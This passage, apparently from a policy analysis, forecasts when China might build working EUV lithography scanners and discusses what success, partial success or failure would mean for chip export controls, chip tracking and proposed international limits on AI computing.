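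Both methods also rest on a single case, ASML's. The range from 2037 to 2044 reflects uncertainty about which years to count from, but not about how much faster or slower than ASML China could be. If China needs between half and one and a half times ASML's 14 years, the product method gives a date between 2032 and 2046. Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV, so the dates also assume that China succeeds as ASML did. State funding makes giving up less likely, but a programme can also continue for two decades without producing a scanner that fabs want, as SMEE's did.

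### What others predict

Beijing's target for working chips from the prototype is 2028, but Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic. Official targets have a poor record. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for domestic production of immersion scanners before 2025 and of EUV machines before 2030. Aishengna started making immersion scanners about a year and a half after the first deadline, and fabs are still testing them.

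Leading figures in China's chip industry seem to expect less progress by 2030 than the roadmap set out. In March 2026 several of them, including a co-founder of SMIC, published proposals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. According to TrendForce, they wrote that China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics but still had to integrate them. One target they suggested was trial operation of a 7 nm production line with only Chinese equipment, and 7 nm chips can be made without EUV.

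Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be able to make many of them. He says ASML's machines worked "at some capacity" in the early 2010s and then took another five to seven years to reach mass production. If China took as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, although Patel didn't give a date for that.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that China would "get there by 2030", without defining the milestone. Tom's Hardware objects in *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* that Chinese companies haven't yet mastered stages, alignment and overlay for immersion scanners, and that the requirements for all three are stricter in EUV. Nvidia also wants to sell more chips in China, so it would benefit if Washington concluded that export controls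 are futile.

In a September report, UBS judged from patents that China is where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before volume production. At ASML's pace, China would reach volume production in 2041. UBS itself said only that China is unlikely to have a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within ten years, according to Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术*. The bank looked mainly at patents for light sources and lasers, where China is relatively strong, and these offer little evidence about its progress on mirrors. China may also be further along than its patents suggest, because a secret project may not patent its best work.

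Ifeng's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind in a November 2026 interview. He was comparing two chip industries rather than predicting when China would have its own EUV machine. He gave the same range in 2024, so either China gained no ground in two years or the figure is very rough. In October he told investors that the chance of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. He has a reason to reassure investors, but Ahn Jin-ho in Seoul, who doesn't work for ASML, also thinks a high-volume Chinese machine is unlikely within a decade.

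Forecasting websites are much more optimistic. In June 2026, 51 forecasters on Metaculus, which combines its members' predictions, gave an 87 percent chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume production process using EUV before 2033. The question's title, *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*, does not specify who made the machine. Another group gave a 90 percent chance that a Chinese EUV machine would be on the market by 2033. The two figures are surprisingly close, since nine years passed between the delivery of ASML's first pre-production machine and the first commercial EUV chips.

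The earliest date comes from Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). In August 2025 the median forecast was November 2027, and by June 2026 it had moved to May 2027. AI Futures Project points out that the answer depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which a single prototype might satisfy.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) used a stricter test. The machines had to process at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030, and those used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations did not count. The crowd forecast was a 45 percent chance, though participants received no score for the question. It closed in December 2024 and the initiative has since ended, so there is no newer figure.

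That 45 percent looks far too high. At 90 wafers an hour, a machine has 40 seconds for each wafer. The NXE:3400C spends about 10 of those seconds on tasks other than exposure. To expose the wafer in the remaining 30 seconds at a dose of 20 mJ/cm², it would need about 92 W at the intermediate focus. Langdao's prototype would deliver about 3 W on generous assumptions. If each mirror reflected 60 percent of the light instead of 70, the machine would need about 500 W.

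| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | China manufactures EUV equipment | May 2027 |
| Beijing | working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Patel | working machines, but few of them | by 2030 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | non-prototype machine at 90 wafers an hour | 45 percent before 2030 |
| Metaculus | volume production with EUV at a Chinese fab | 87 percent before 2033 |
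| UBS | viable alternative to ASML's machines | unlikely before 2036 |
| Ahn | machine for high-volume manufacturing | unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | large-scale commercial use at 5 nm or below | 2037 to 2044 |

The Metaculus forecasters could still be right about 2033 if Beijing pays for production that loses money. In 2013 ASML shipped the NXE:3300B, which had an 80 W source and wasn't good enough for commercial production. The product method puts a comparable Chinese machine between 2030 and 2032, and a state-backed fab might use it to make chips. But Zeiss had largely worked out how to make the mirrors by 2013, and China may not have done so by 2032.

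### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

An early working chip is more plausible than early volume production, because China's advantages mostly help it build an EUV machine, and most of its disadvantages make it harder to get that machine working reliably and use it in a fab.

A Chinese team can skip the years ASML spent choosing a design for its light source. The industry method includes those years, so subtracting some of them makes sense. The product method starts from a 2006 or 2008 machine, which already excludes most of them, so subtracting them again would count the same advantage twice.

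Salvaged machines and recruits help in a similar way. But *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that access to a machine isn't enough to learn everything ASML learned from integrating the system, working with suppliers and maintaining machines in the field.

Money constrains China less than it did ASML. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's main state investment fund for chips, has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. ASML spent roughly a sixth of that amount on EUV research, not counting its suppliers' spending. China can afford to fund several light sources at once and pay for mirror factories before anyone knows whether the scanner will work. But running more projects spreads its few experienced engineers more thinly.

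Demand could also be larger than it was for ASML, whose early customers bought tens of EUV machines a year, mostly for smartphone chips. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese companies could want more than 100 a year for AI chips. The prospect of that demand gives suppliers a reason to invest now, but demand will speed up learning only once there are machines to deliver.

China's supplier base is probably the biggest reason to expect delays. Zeiss and Trumpf were world leaders before they worked on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university and state laboratories. A scanner can't be finished until every part is ready, so even excellent progress on light sources won't help much if the mirrors arrive five years later.

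Chinese fabs are also weaker partners than the fabs ASML worked with. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, compared with $8 billion for SMIC in 2024. TSMC's EUV director described TSMC and ASML as "one team". When a test wafer fails, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or one of hundreds of other steps caused it, which is harder at a fab whose yields are already low. SMIC's success with multi-patterning shows that it has very capable engineers, but few of them have run an EUV process.

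Measuring tools would help them find faults, and China is short of those too. Chinese suppliers provided about 25 percent of measurement equipment in 2025, compared with more than 40 percent of etching and deposition equipment, according to Tom's Hardware.

These considerations roughly offset each other for volume production. Without AI, the product method's late 2030s would still be a sensible estimate.

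### How much AI could shorten the work

ASML developed EUV without anything like today's AI. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading ones, so the Shenzhen team can get much of this capability without access to American models.

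Besides writing the machine's software, AI could help calculate how to distort mask patterns so that they print correctly. It could also help simulate how a tin droplet changes shape after the first laser pulse, so that engineers test only the most promising settings. If a particular fault came up, AI could search decades of EUV papers and patents for a solution. AI Futures Project expects automated laboratories and AI researchers to become useful later, by running more experiments and learning more from each one.

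Other steps take a fixed amount of time however good the analysis is:

- Opticians need months to polish and measure each projection mirror.
- To learn whether a collector lasts as long as ASML's did in 2019, engineers have to run the source for more than three weeks.
- Chemists have to expose a new resist to EUV light and inspect the result.
- A complex chip can spend four months in the fab, so a team that waits for finished chips before making its next change gets only three attempts a year.
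- A fab needs about a year of continuous running to find out whether a scanner is reliable.

More machines would allow more tests at once, and better simulations would reduce the number of tests, but neither would shorten a one-year reliability trial to a month.

A simple formula gives a sense of the effect:

time needed = original time × (1 − s + s / k)

Here s is the share of the original time that goes to work AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that work. The product method's later date is 2039, about 12 years from the start of 2027. If AI makes a third of the work ten times faster, the remaining time falls to 8.4 years and the date moves to 2035. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the date moves to 2033. Making a third of the work infinitely fast, rather than ten times faster, would save only about five more months.

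The share matters much more than the speed, but nobody seems to have measured it for lithography, so a third is a guess. It could be lower, because much of ASML's delay came from problems that appeared only when a machine ran for a long time. It could also rise if AI systems learn to run laboratories and control polishing equipment. AI is the best reason to take dates in the early 2030s seriously, even though China's present machines give little support for them.

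### Signs that should change the estimate

A reasonable central estimate for volume production is about 2036, with perhaps a one in six chance of it happening before 2033. AI Futures Project advises against paying much attention to single announcements, and that applies especially to patents, efficiency records and light sources switched off at trade fairs. Several other developments would be much more informative:

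- If the Shenzhen machine prints fine lines across a full exposure field by the end of 2027, the estimate should stay roughly where it is. If it hasn't exposed a wafer by the end of 2028, the estimate should move back two or three years.
- A Chinese institute that could make matching sets of projection mirrors for several machines would remove the largest known obstacle. This should bring the date forward by more than any other technical result.
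- A source that delivered 100 W at the intermediate focus for weeks, with a measured rate of collector wear, would be worth a year or two. The same power in short bursts would mean much less.
- Three or four copies of one EUV design at a SMIC fab would show that the builders no longer depend on whatever parts they can salvage. If this happened before 2030, volume production in the early 2030s would become likely.
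- Regular orders for Chinese EUV mask blanks, resist and inspection tools would suggest that a fab was preparing for production. Their suppliers might be easier to observe than the secret machine itself.
- Immersion scanners will provide an earlier test. In September 2025 Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance that a Chinese one would be in volume production somewhere before 2028. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China won't have machines good enough for AI chips, at a useful scale, until into the 2030s. If Aishengna delivers close to 20 scanners in 2027 and a fab publishes good throughput and yield figures, the EUV estimate should move forward by about a year. If the scanners are still on trial in 2029, the optimistic EUV forecasts will be very hard to defend.
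- A teardown that found EUV-printed layers in a phone or AI chip on general sale would be the strongest evidence of all, particularly if later teardowns found the same process in large numbers of chips.

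## What success, partial success or failure would change for export controls

China's lithography projects are at very different stages, and a different restriction holds back each of them.

| Case | Where the parts come from | Wafers exposed | Volume in 2026 | Restriction that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV scanners | mainly Europe and the United States | since 2006 | about 65 machines | ban on sales to China |
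| SMIC's 7 nm-class chips | scanners imported from ASML | yes, for chips on sale | roughly 240,000 to 720,000 wafers | licences for more immersion scanners |
| Chinese immersion scanners | mostly China, with critical parts from Japan and reportedly German lenses | yes, in trials | 5 to 12 machines | controls on parts |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | China, plus salvaged and secondhand foreign parts | none reported | 1 machine | controls on parts, and Zeiss selling EUV mirrors only to ASML |
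| Langdao's EUV light source | 90 percent Chinese, by its own account | none | 1 prototype | ban on EUV scanners, since it has none to work with |

China's home-grown immersion DUV scanner is moving towards limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). No Chinese EUV project has got that far. But only SMIC has real commercial volume, and it depends on foreign scanners.

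### How many chips a few EUV machines could make

A simple formula gives the yearly output of a group of EUV scanners:

chips per year = (scanners × wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime / EUV layers) × chips per wafer × yield

A wafer goes through the scanner once for each EUV layer, so the part in brackets is the number of finished wafers. Suppose each chip has 15 EUV layers, a wafer holds 60 large AI chips, and 40 percent of those chips work.

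One machine that exposes 10 wafers an hour and runs 20 percent of the time can finish 1,168 wafers a year, which yield about 28,000 chips. Ten machines that expose 50 wafers an hour and run half the time can finish 146,000 wafers a year, which yield about 3.5 million chips, or 125 times as many.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. One poor EUV machine would add about 2 percent to Huawei's total, while ten mediocre ones would add 3.5 million chips, more than tripling it. If each of those added chips matched an Nvidia H100, together they would have about four times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips, but only 15 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

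ASML has shipped hundreds of EUV machines. On AI Futures Project's assumptions, China would need about 66 mediocre machines of its own to match the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 chips, and Nvidia's output will have grown by the time China could build them.

The results change a lot with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | One machine | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 3.5 million |
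| Yield of 12 percent | 8,400 | 1.1 million |
| Uptime of 36 percent | 50,000 | 2.5 million |
| 6 EUV layers | 70,000 | 8.8 million |

A yield of 40 percent is optimistic for a chip that fills the exposure field. The 12 percent in the table is Epoch AI's example for a die of 800 square millimetres. Paul Triolo reports in *Innovation under Pressure* that SMIC was getting fewer than ten good Ascend dies from a wafer of about 60. But Huawei can avoid much of this loss by joining two smaller dies. If a wafer holds 140 dies of 400 square millimetres and 35 percent work, it gives 24 pairs, the same number of chips as in the original calculation.

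Running at full speed half the time would also be remarkable for a new machine, since ASML's busier EUV scanners averaged about 36 percent of their rated output in 2022.

A fab can partly choose how many layers it prints with EUV. If it has few EUV scanners, it could use them only for the layers that would otherwise need multi-patterning. SMIC's N+3 process seems to have six such layers. Limiting EUV to those layers could let the fab make two and a half times as many chips with the same machines. Triolo expects that even partial use of EUV would make large dies noticeably cheaper.

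The light source is a harder constraint. A scanner otherwise like ASML's NXE:3400C would need about 8 W at the intermediate focus to expose 10 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and about 44 W to expose 50. If each mirror reflected 60 percent of the light instead of 70, those figures would rise to about 43 W and 240 W. Langdao's prototype would deliver about 3 W at best. The number of EUV machines in China will therefore be a poor guide to its chip output unless outsiders also learn how well the machines work.

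### What would limit production next

In the ten-machine case, China would produce about 12,000 wafers a month, roughly as many as Huawei's phone and AI chips already use. EUV would at first give China better chips rather than many more wafers.

Those chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At six stacks each, 3.5 million chips would take 21 million stacks, about twice as many as Chinese companies bought abroad before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Triolo warns that forecasts of Chinese HBM often confuse the number of memory wafers a company can make with the number of finished stacks it can sell. A stack works only if all its layers do. If each added layer has a 5 percent chance of ruining the stack, only 66 percent of eight-layer stacks and 54 percent of twelve-layer stacks work.

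CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to assemble HBM stacks and is due to start production there by late 2026. Packaging the processor and its memory together is another possible limit, because one bad joint can waste several good dies.

EUV production also requires masks, which are made with electron-beam machines called mask writers. Intel's subsidiary IMS Nanofabrication is the leading maker of the fastest kind, and NuFlare of Japan is its main rival. Triolo found no Chinese supplier with a comparable machine proven in production. But a fab needs only a few mask writers, so imported ones already in China might be enough to start with.

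### If Chinese EUV fails through the 2030s

If China failed to build its own EUV machines, the ban on exporting them to China would keep its full value, and the supply of immersion scanners would largely determine how many advanced chips China could make.

Huawei already has a plan for this outcome. Triolo expects it to rely on larger clusters, better packaging, more memory bandwidth and faster links between chips. The company says such methods will give its chips a transistor density comparable to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Huawei currently calculates the density of stacked dies by dividing their total number of transistors by the area of only one die. If it keeps doing so, it could reach this target without printing finer lines.

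Control over repairs could become more powerful as China's imported scanners age. These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often by ASML's own engineers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). But even if China failed at EUV, it could still succeed with immersion scanners and gradually replace the machines that ASML refused to repair.

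If China failed to build a working EUV scanner, controls on finished chips would matter more than in any other outcome, because China could get the best chips only by importing them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that chips controlled by US rules were 23.6 times as powerful as those that weren't, but that proposed changes to the rules could shrink the gap to 3.54 times. It also found that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips at a common level of precision doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the larger gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the smaller one about two and a half. The US could therefore lose about four years of its lead by selling China better chips, even if China never made its own.

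The Dutch would have little reason to abandon the EUV ban, since ASML can't make enough of the machines for its other customers. Restrictions on immersion scanners would remain harder to agree on because they cost ASML sales every year. In negotiations, Washington could offer Beijing machines it couldn't get anywhere else. That would be a valuable concession, but American officials might also conclude that they could wait indefinitely instead of bargaining.

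### If China runs a few machines for the state

A handful of Chinese EUV scanners making tens of thousands of chips a year would change much less than a commercial breakthrough, though they would probably get as much attention. The ban on EUV sales would still keep China from making millions of advanced chips.

If China could make chips with its own EUV machines, the ban on selling it EUV machines would no longer keep such chips from its military. But a military that needs tens of thousands of AI chips can already get them from SMIC, which makes them without EUV. Chips made with EUV would be more efficient, which matters in drones and satellites, where power is scarce. The ban's strategic value lies mostly in limiting large data centres.

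Controls on components would become more important because even a small fleet uses up parts. Ten machines could need about 160 new or restored collector mirrors a year. China would have to keep making these mirrors or buying parts for them, which would give intelligence agencies more chances to trace the suppliers. Refusing repairs would have no direct effect, because ASML never sold these machines. China would still want to import almost as many finished chips as before.

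A working Chinese machine might weaken allied support for export controls even if it made few chips. ASML and its supporters could argue that the ban had failed, and to rebut them Washington would need production figures that Beijing keeps secret. Beijing would also have a reason to exaggerate its output in talks, and foreigners would struggle to tell a small state programme from early volume production.

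### If China reaches volume production with imported parts

Refusing to sell China complete EUV scanners would no longer keep it from making chips with EUV in quantity. The most important controls would be on parts and materials. Because Japanese companies lead in photoresist, mask blanks and mask inspection, Japan's agreement to the controls could matter more than the Netherlands'.

Export bans would take effect at different speeds, depending on the product. A fab can't stockpile resist for long, so stopping exports could disrupt production within the year. Mask writers last for years, so refusing to sell new ones would mainly limit growth. A ban on ordinary pumps and valves might achieve very little.

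Restrictions on repair would matter again if China's EUV machines contained foreign lasers or stages that only the manufacturers of those parts could fix. Controls on finished chips would still keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, but those buyers would have a decent alternative.

Each side could then hurt the other quickly. Japan depends on Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and Triolo reports that China already applies a special presumption of denial to exports of controlled goods to Japan. Tokyo might therefore refuse to restrict resist unless Washington helped it find other supplies of these metals. Tom's Hardware describes a European think tank's proposal to put similar pressure on China by restricting exports of older chipmaking tools in response to Chinese limits on rare earths.

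This situation might favour a deal, since both governments would have something to lose. But the situation would be unstable, because China would be working to replace every part and material that foreigners could withhold. For example, a threat to stop supplying resist would lose its force once a Chinese company could make resist itself.

### If China makes everything at home

If the effort succeeded, controls on machines, parts and repairs would no longer stop China from making chips with EUV. ASML would also lose much of its reason to support the controls, because they would take away customers without protecting its technology.

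The United States could still refuse to sell finished chips, but Chinese suppliers already have a large share of their home market. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that they will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. Refusing sales would still have some value as long as Nvidia's chips were much better, and they probably would be, because ASML will keep improving its machines. A Chinese fab that reached volume production in the late 2030s with the equivalent of a 2019 scanner would be almost two decades behind in lithography.

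China might also begin to export AI chips or scanners. From 2014 to 2025, its capacity to make older kinds of chips grew four times as fast as world demand, and CSIS estimates that it has about half of the global capacity for those chips. If China did the same with AI chips or scanners, it could supply countries that the United States restricts, such as Russia and Iran.

If China succeeded, the United States could no longer offer it access to lithography in return for concessions, and neither government could easily shut off the other's supply of chips. Any limit on AI computing would then have to serve both governments' interests, and both would have to be able to trust the inspections.

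### Tighten now or keep China buying

The American Enterprise Institute's report, by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, argues for tightening controls on immersion scanners while the American lead lasts. It recommends controls based on what a machine can do instead of what the buyer promises to use it for, a presumption against sales anywhere in China, and an end to servicing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), another Washington think tank, takes a similar view. It calls the EUV ban "remarkably successful" and argues that immersion scanners now let China get around it.

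Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, enough to make several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. This appears to assume that the machines run at nearly full rated speed all year. If each scanner averages 2,000 wafers a day and each finished wafer needs 40 exposures, 90 scanners could make about 1.6 million finished wafers a year. That is still more than ten times what Huawei needs, so their main point holds. But it also weakens the case for blocking new sales, because the scanners already in China can keep Huawei supplied.

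Triolo takes the opposite view, writing that relaxing the controls on chipmaking equipment is "the only way" Washington can slow the development of Chinese tools. The best evidence for this comes from memory makers. After YMTC lost access to American tools in 2022, it had to rely on the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura, which gained production experience they would otherwise have lacked. Triolo reports that YMTC now has a production line for advanced flash memory that uses only Chinese tools.

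But it may be too late to return to the old arrangement. Chinese fabs know that Washington could restore the controls after any election, and Beijing expects them to buy Chinese equipment for much of their new capacity. If the controls were relaxed, the fabs would probably buy more foreign tools for a few years but keep their Chinese suppliers. This strategy is also hard to apply to EUV, because keeping China dependent on foreign EUV scanners would require selling it some. SMIC would then gain the experience that the 2019 ban denied it, while any delay to the Shenzhen project would be uncertain.

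### Control parts, chips and cloud computing

Fedasiuk and Torres support component controls too, but only after controls on complete machines. They argue that building a scanner from separate parts is much harder than buying one. That order is right for immersion scanners, which China can still buy. For EUV, component controls should come first, because sales of complete machines to China are already banned and the Shenzhen team is building from parts. The most useful targets would be specialised goods with few makers, such as mask writers, mask blanks, inspection tools and resist, because officials can watch a few suppliers much more easily than thousands of valve distributors.

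Others focus more on finished chips and the cloud companies that rent them out. Congress is pursuing controls on tools and chips together. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that Senate leaders planned to add the MATCH Act and two other China bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill.

Chip controls need better enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 500 km from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because congestion can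 also cause delays.

Inspectors could also visit data centres, though they would have to check that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald describe an American indictment in which smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after shipping the real ones to China. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls is also short of money and modern technology.

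These methods would work whether or not Chinese EUV succeeded, which is their main advantage over tool controls. But they apply only to chips that pass through an American or allied seller, which excludes the chips SMIC makes for Huawei. If China could make millions of good chips at home, stricter checks on Nvidia's exports would cover a shrinking share of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

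### Stay ahead by moving faster

Another strategy is to worry less about what China has and improve American and allied technology as quickly as possible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has called the chip controls a "failure", is among those who think losing Chinese customers weakens American companies. Triolo similarly argues that chip designers and toolmakers need large research budgets to stay competitive. The US government's planned investment in xLight, which is developing a stronger EUV source, fits this strategy, but a government can fund research and restrict exports at the same time.

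If performance keeps doubling every 1.43 years, a country that stays three years behind will have chips about a quarter as powerful as the leader's. It can partly compensate by making more of them. Faster innovation therefore helps the leader most when the other country can't expand its output, and the controls on scanners are meant to limit that output.

### Trade restraint for an agreement

Some researchers want to use control over the chip supply to support an international limit on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research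 Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction.

Under the proposal, the coalition would have to find existing AI chips and track new ones as fabs made them. Scher and colleagues write that this tracking relies on the concentration of the chip supply chain. EUV scanners are an especially good place to start because only ASML makes them. ASML knows who bought each machine, and its engineers visit the machines regularly, so for now nobody can build a new EUV fab without ASML knowing. If a Chinese company also made EUV scanners, inspectors would need its records too, and China might not give them complete ones.

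A small secret programme could matter under such strict limits. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at a precision suited to training. If the 28,000 chips from one poorly performing EUV machine matched H100s and ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would reach the treaty's limit in about 25 hours.

Inspectors would have to count immersion scanners as well as EUV machines, because SMIC makes AI chips without EUV. ASML also makes nearly all immersion scanners, but Chinese ones are already in trials, so ASML's sales records will probably become incomplete years before China has a production EUV scanner.

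Inspectors could monitor the fabs instead. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that rival governments could easily verify a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, because only dozens of fabs make them and those fabs are large, expensive and fragile. Satellite images and electricity use would help show whether a fab had closed. They judge that governments already have the technology to verify a shutdown, but that inspecting operating fabs would take significant work. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on the number of chips.

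A second EUV supplier wouldn't ruin this plan if its government had joined the agreement and accepted inspections. A fab that makes millions of chips is hard to hide, whoever built its scanners. A single scanner in a state laboratory would be much easier to hide, and company sales records would reveal little about its construction if it used salvaged parts, as the Shenzhen prototype did.

Barnett and colleagues add that a government acting alone might impose a moratorium as a last resort. The United States could attempt this only while it and its allies controlled supplies that every advanced fab needed, so Chinese self-sufficiency would remove that option. Scher and colleagues warn that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait to reach an agreement.

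Washington may also give up chip controls in return for something other than limits on AI, such as soybean purchases or rare earths. It would then have less to offer China for those limits. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Washington has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024 and has considered easing them.

### Do export controls always fail in the end?

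Export controls nearly always stop working eventually, because other countries learn to make the controlled product or something better replaces it. But a government can't tell from this whether a particular control will last three years or thirty, and there are historical examples of both.

Some earlier attempts to withhold technology failed quickly. American secrecy about the atomic bomb didn't prevent a Soviet test in 1949, four years after the first American one. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying chips for a Chinese supercomputer, and the next year China had the world's fastest supercomputer, built with processors it had designed itself. The United States tightened its rules on commercial satellites in 1999, which encouraged European companies to build satellites without American parts. Congress allowed the government to relax the rules in 2013.

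Other restrictions lasted much longer. From the start of the Cold War until 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965, but the first Soviet copies appeared only in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union then fell further behind as Western chips improved. Its economy would have struggled to keep up even without CoCom, so the controls explain only part of the gap. Companies also evaded them. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

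Jet engines may be the closest comparison to EUV scanners. Their principles are public, but making their parts takes manufacturing skill that engineers learn over many years. China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s and was still buying Russian engines for new fighters three decades later. But Russia was willing to sell, so Chinese manufacturers faced less pressure to succeed than they do with EUV.

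These examples suggest that controls last longest when a product is very hard to manufacture, few countries make it, and all of them refuse to sell. They fail soonest when the target can already do most of the manufacturing itself or buy the product elsewhere. EUV machines meet the conditions for a long-lasting control better than almost any other product. But China is a much stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was, with the world's largest electronics industry, private companies that want the machines, and former ASML engineers.

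Chipmaking offers a fairer test because China has faced controls on different tools, and the controls on etching tools are failing much faster than the control on EUV. YMTC could run a line on Chinese tools within about four years of losing American equipment. No Chinese EUV machine is known to have exposed a wafer, more than seven years after the United States stopped the first EUV sale. CSIS complains that the debate over these controls often ignores real-world data, and this comparison helps explain why both sides can find examples that suit them.

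### What a delay is worth

A control that eventually fails can still be worth having if the years before it fails matter most. If AI systems will soon do most AI research, the country with the most computing power in the next few years could gain an advantage that later Chinese chips wouldn't undo. An EUV ban that lasts until about 2036 would cover that period. If AI changes the world over several decades, a ten-year delay matters less relative to the lost sales and strengthened Chinese toolmakers.

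Chinese chips are years behind, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese developers have narrowed the AI gap with imported chips, chips they rent abroad, efficient software and ideas from published research, none of which an EUV ban can stop.

Chips matter more for how much work AI can do than for how good the best model is. A company needs computing power every time someone uses its model, and Fedasiuk and Torres argue that a chip shortage already keeps Chinese labs from serving customers around the world. A shortage would also limit how many copies of a model could work as researchers, programmers or hackers. China could therefore have a model nearly as good as the best American one but run far fewer copies of it.

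Extra time helps the United States only if the country uses it. People who fear a loss of control over AI would want to use it to make AI safer or negotiate limits while only a few places can make advanced chips. If American companies instead spend those years building more powerful systems as fast as they can, the ban preserves their lead over China but leaves no more time to make those systems safe. It might even leave less if Chinese leaders respond to falling behind by taking more risks.
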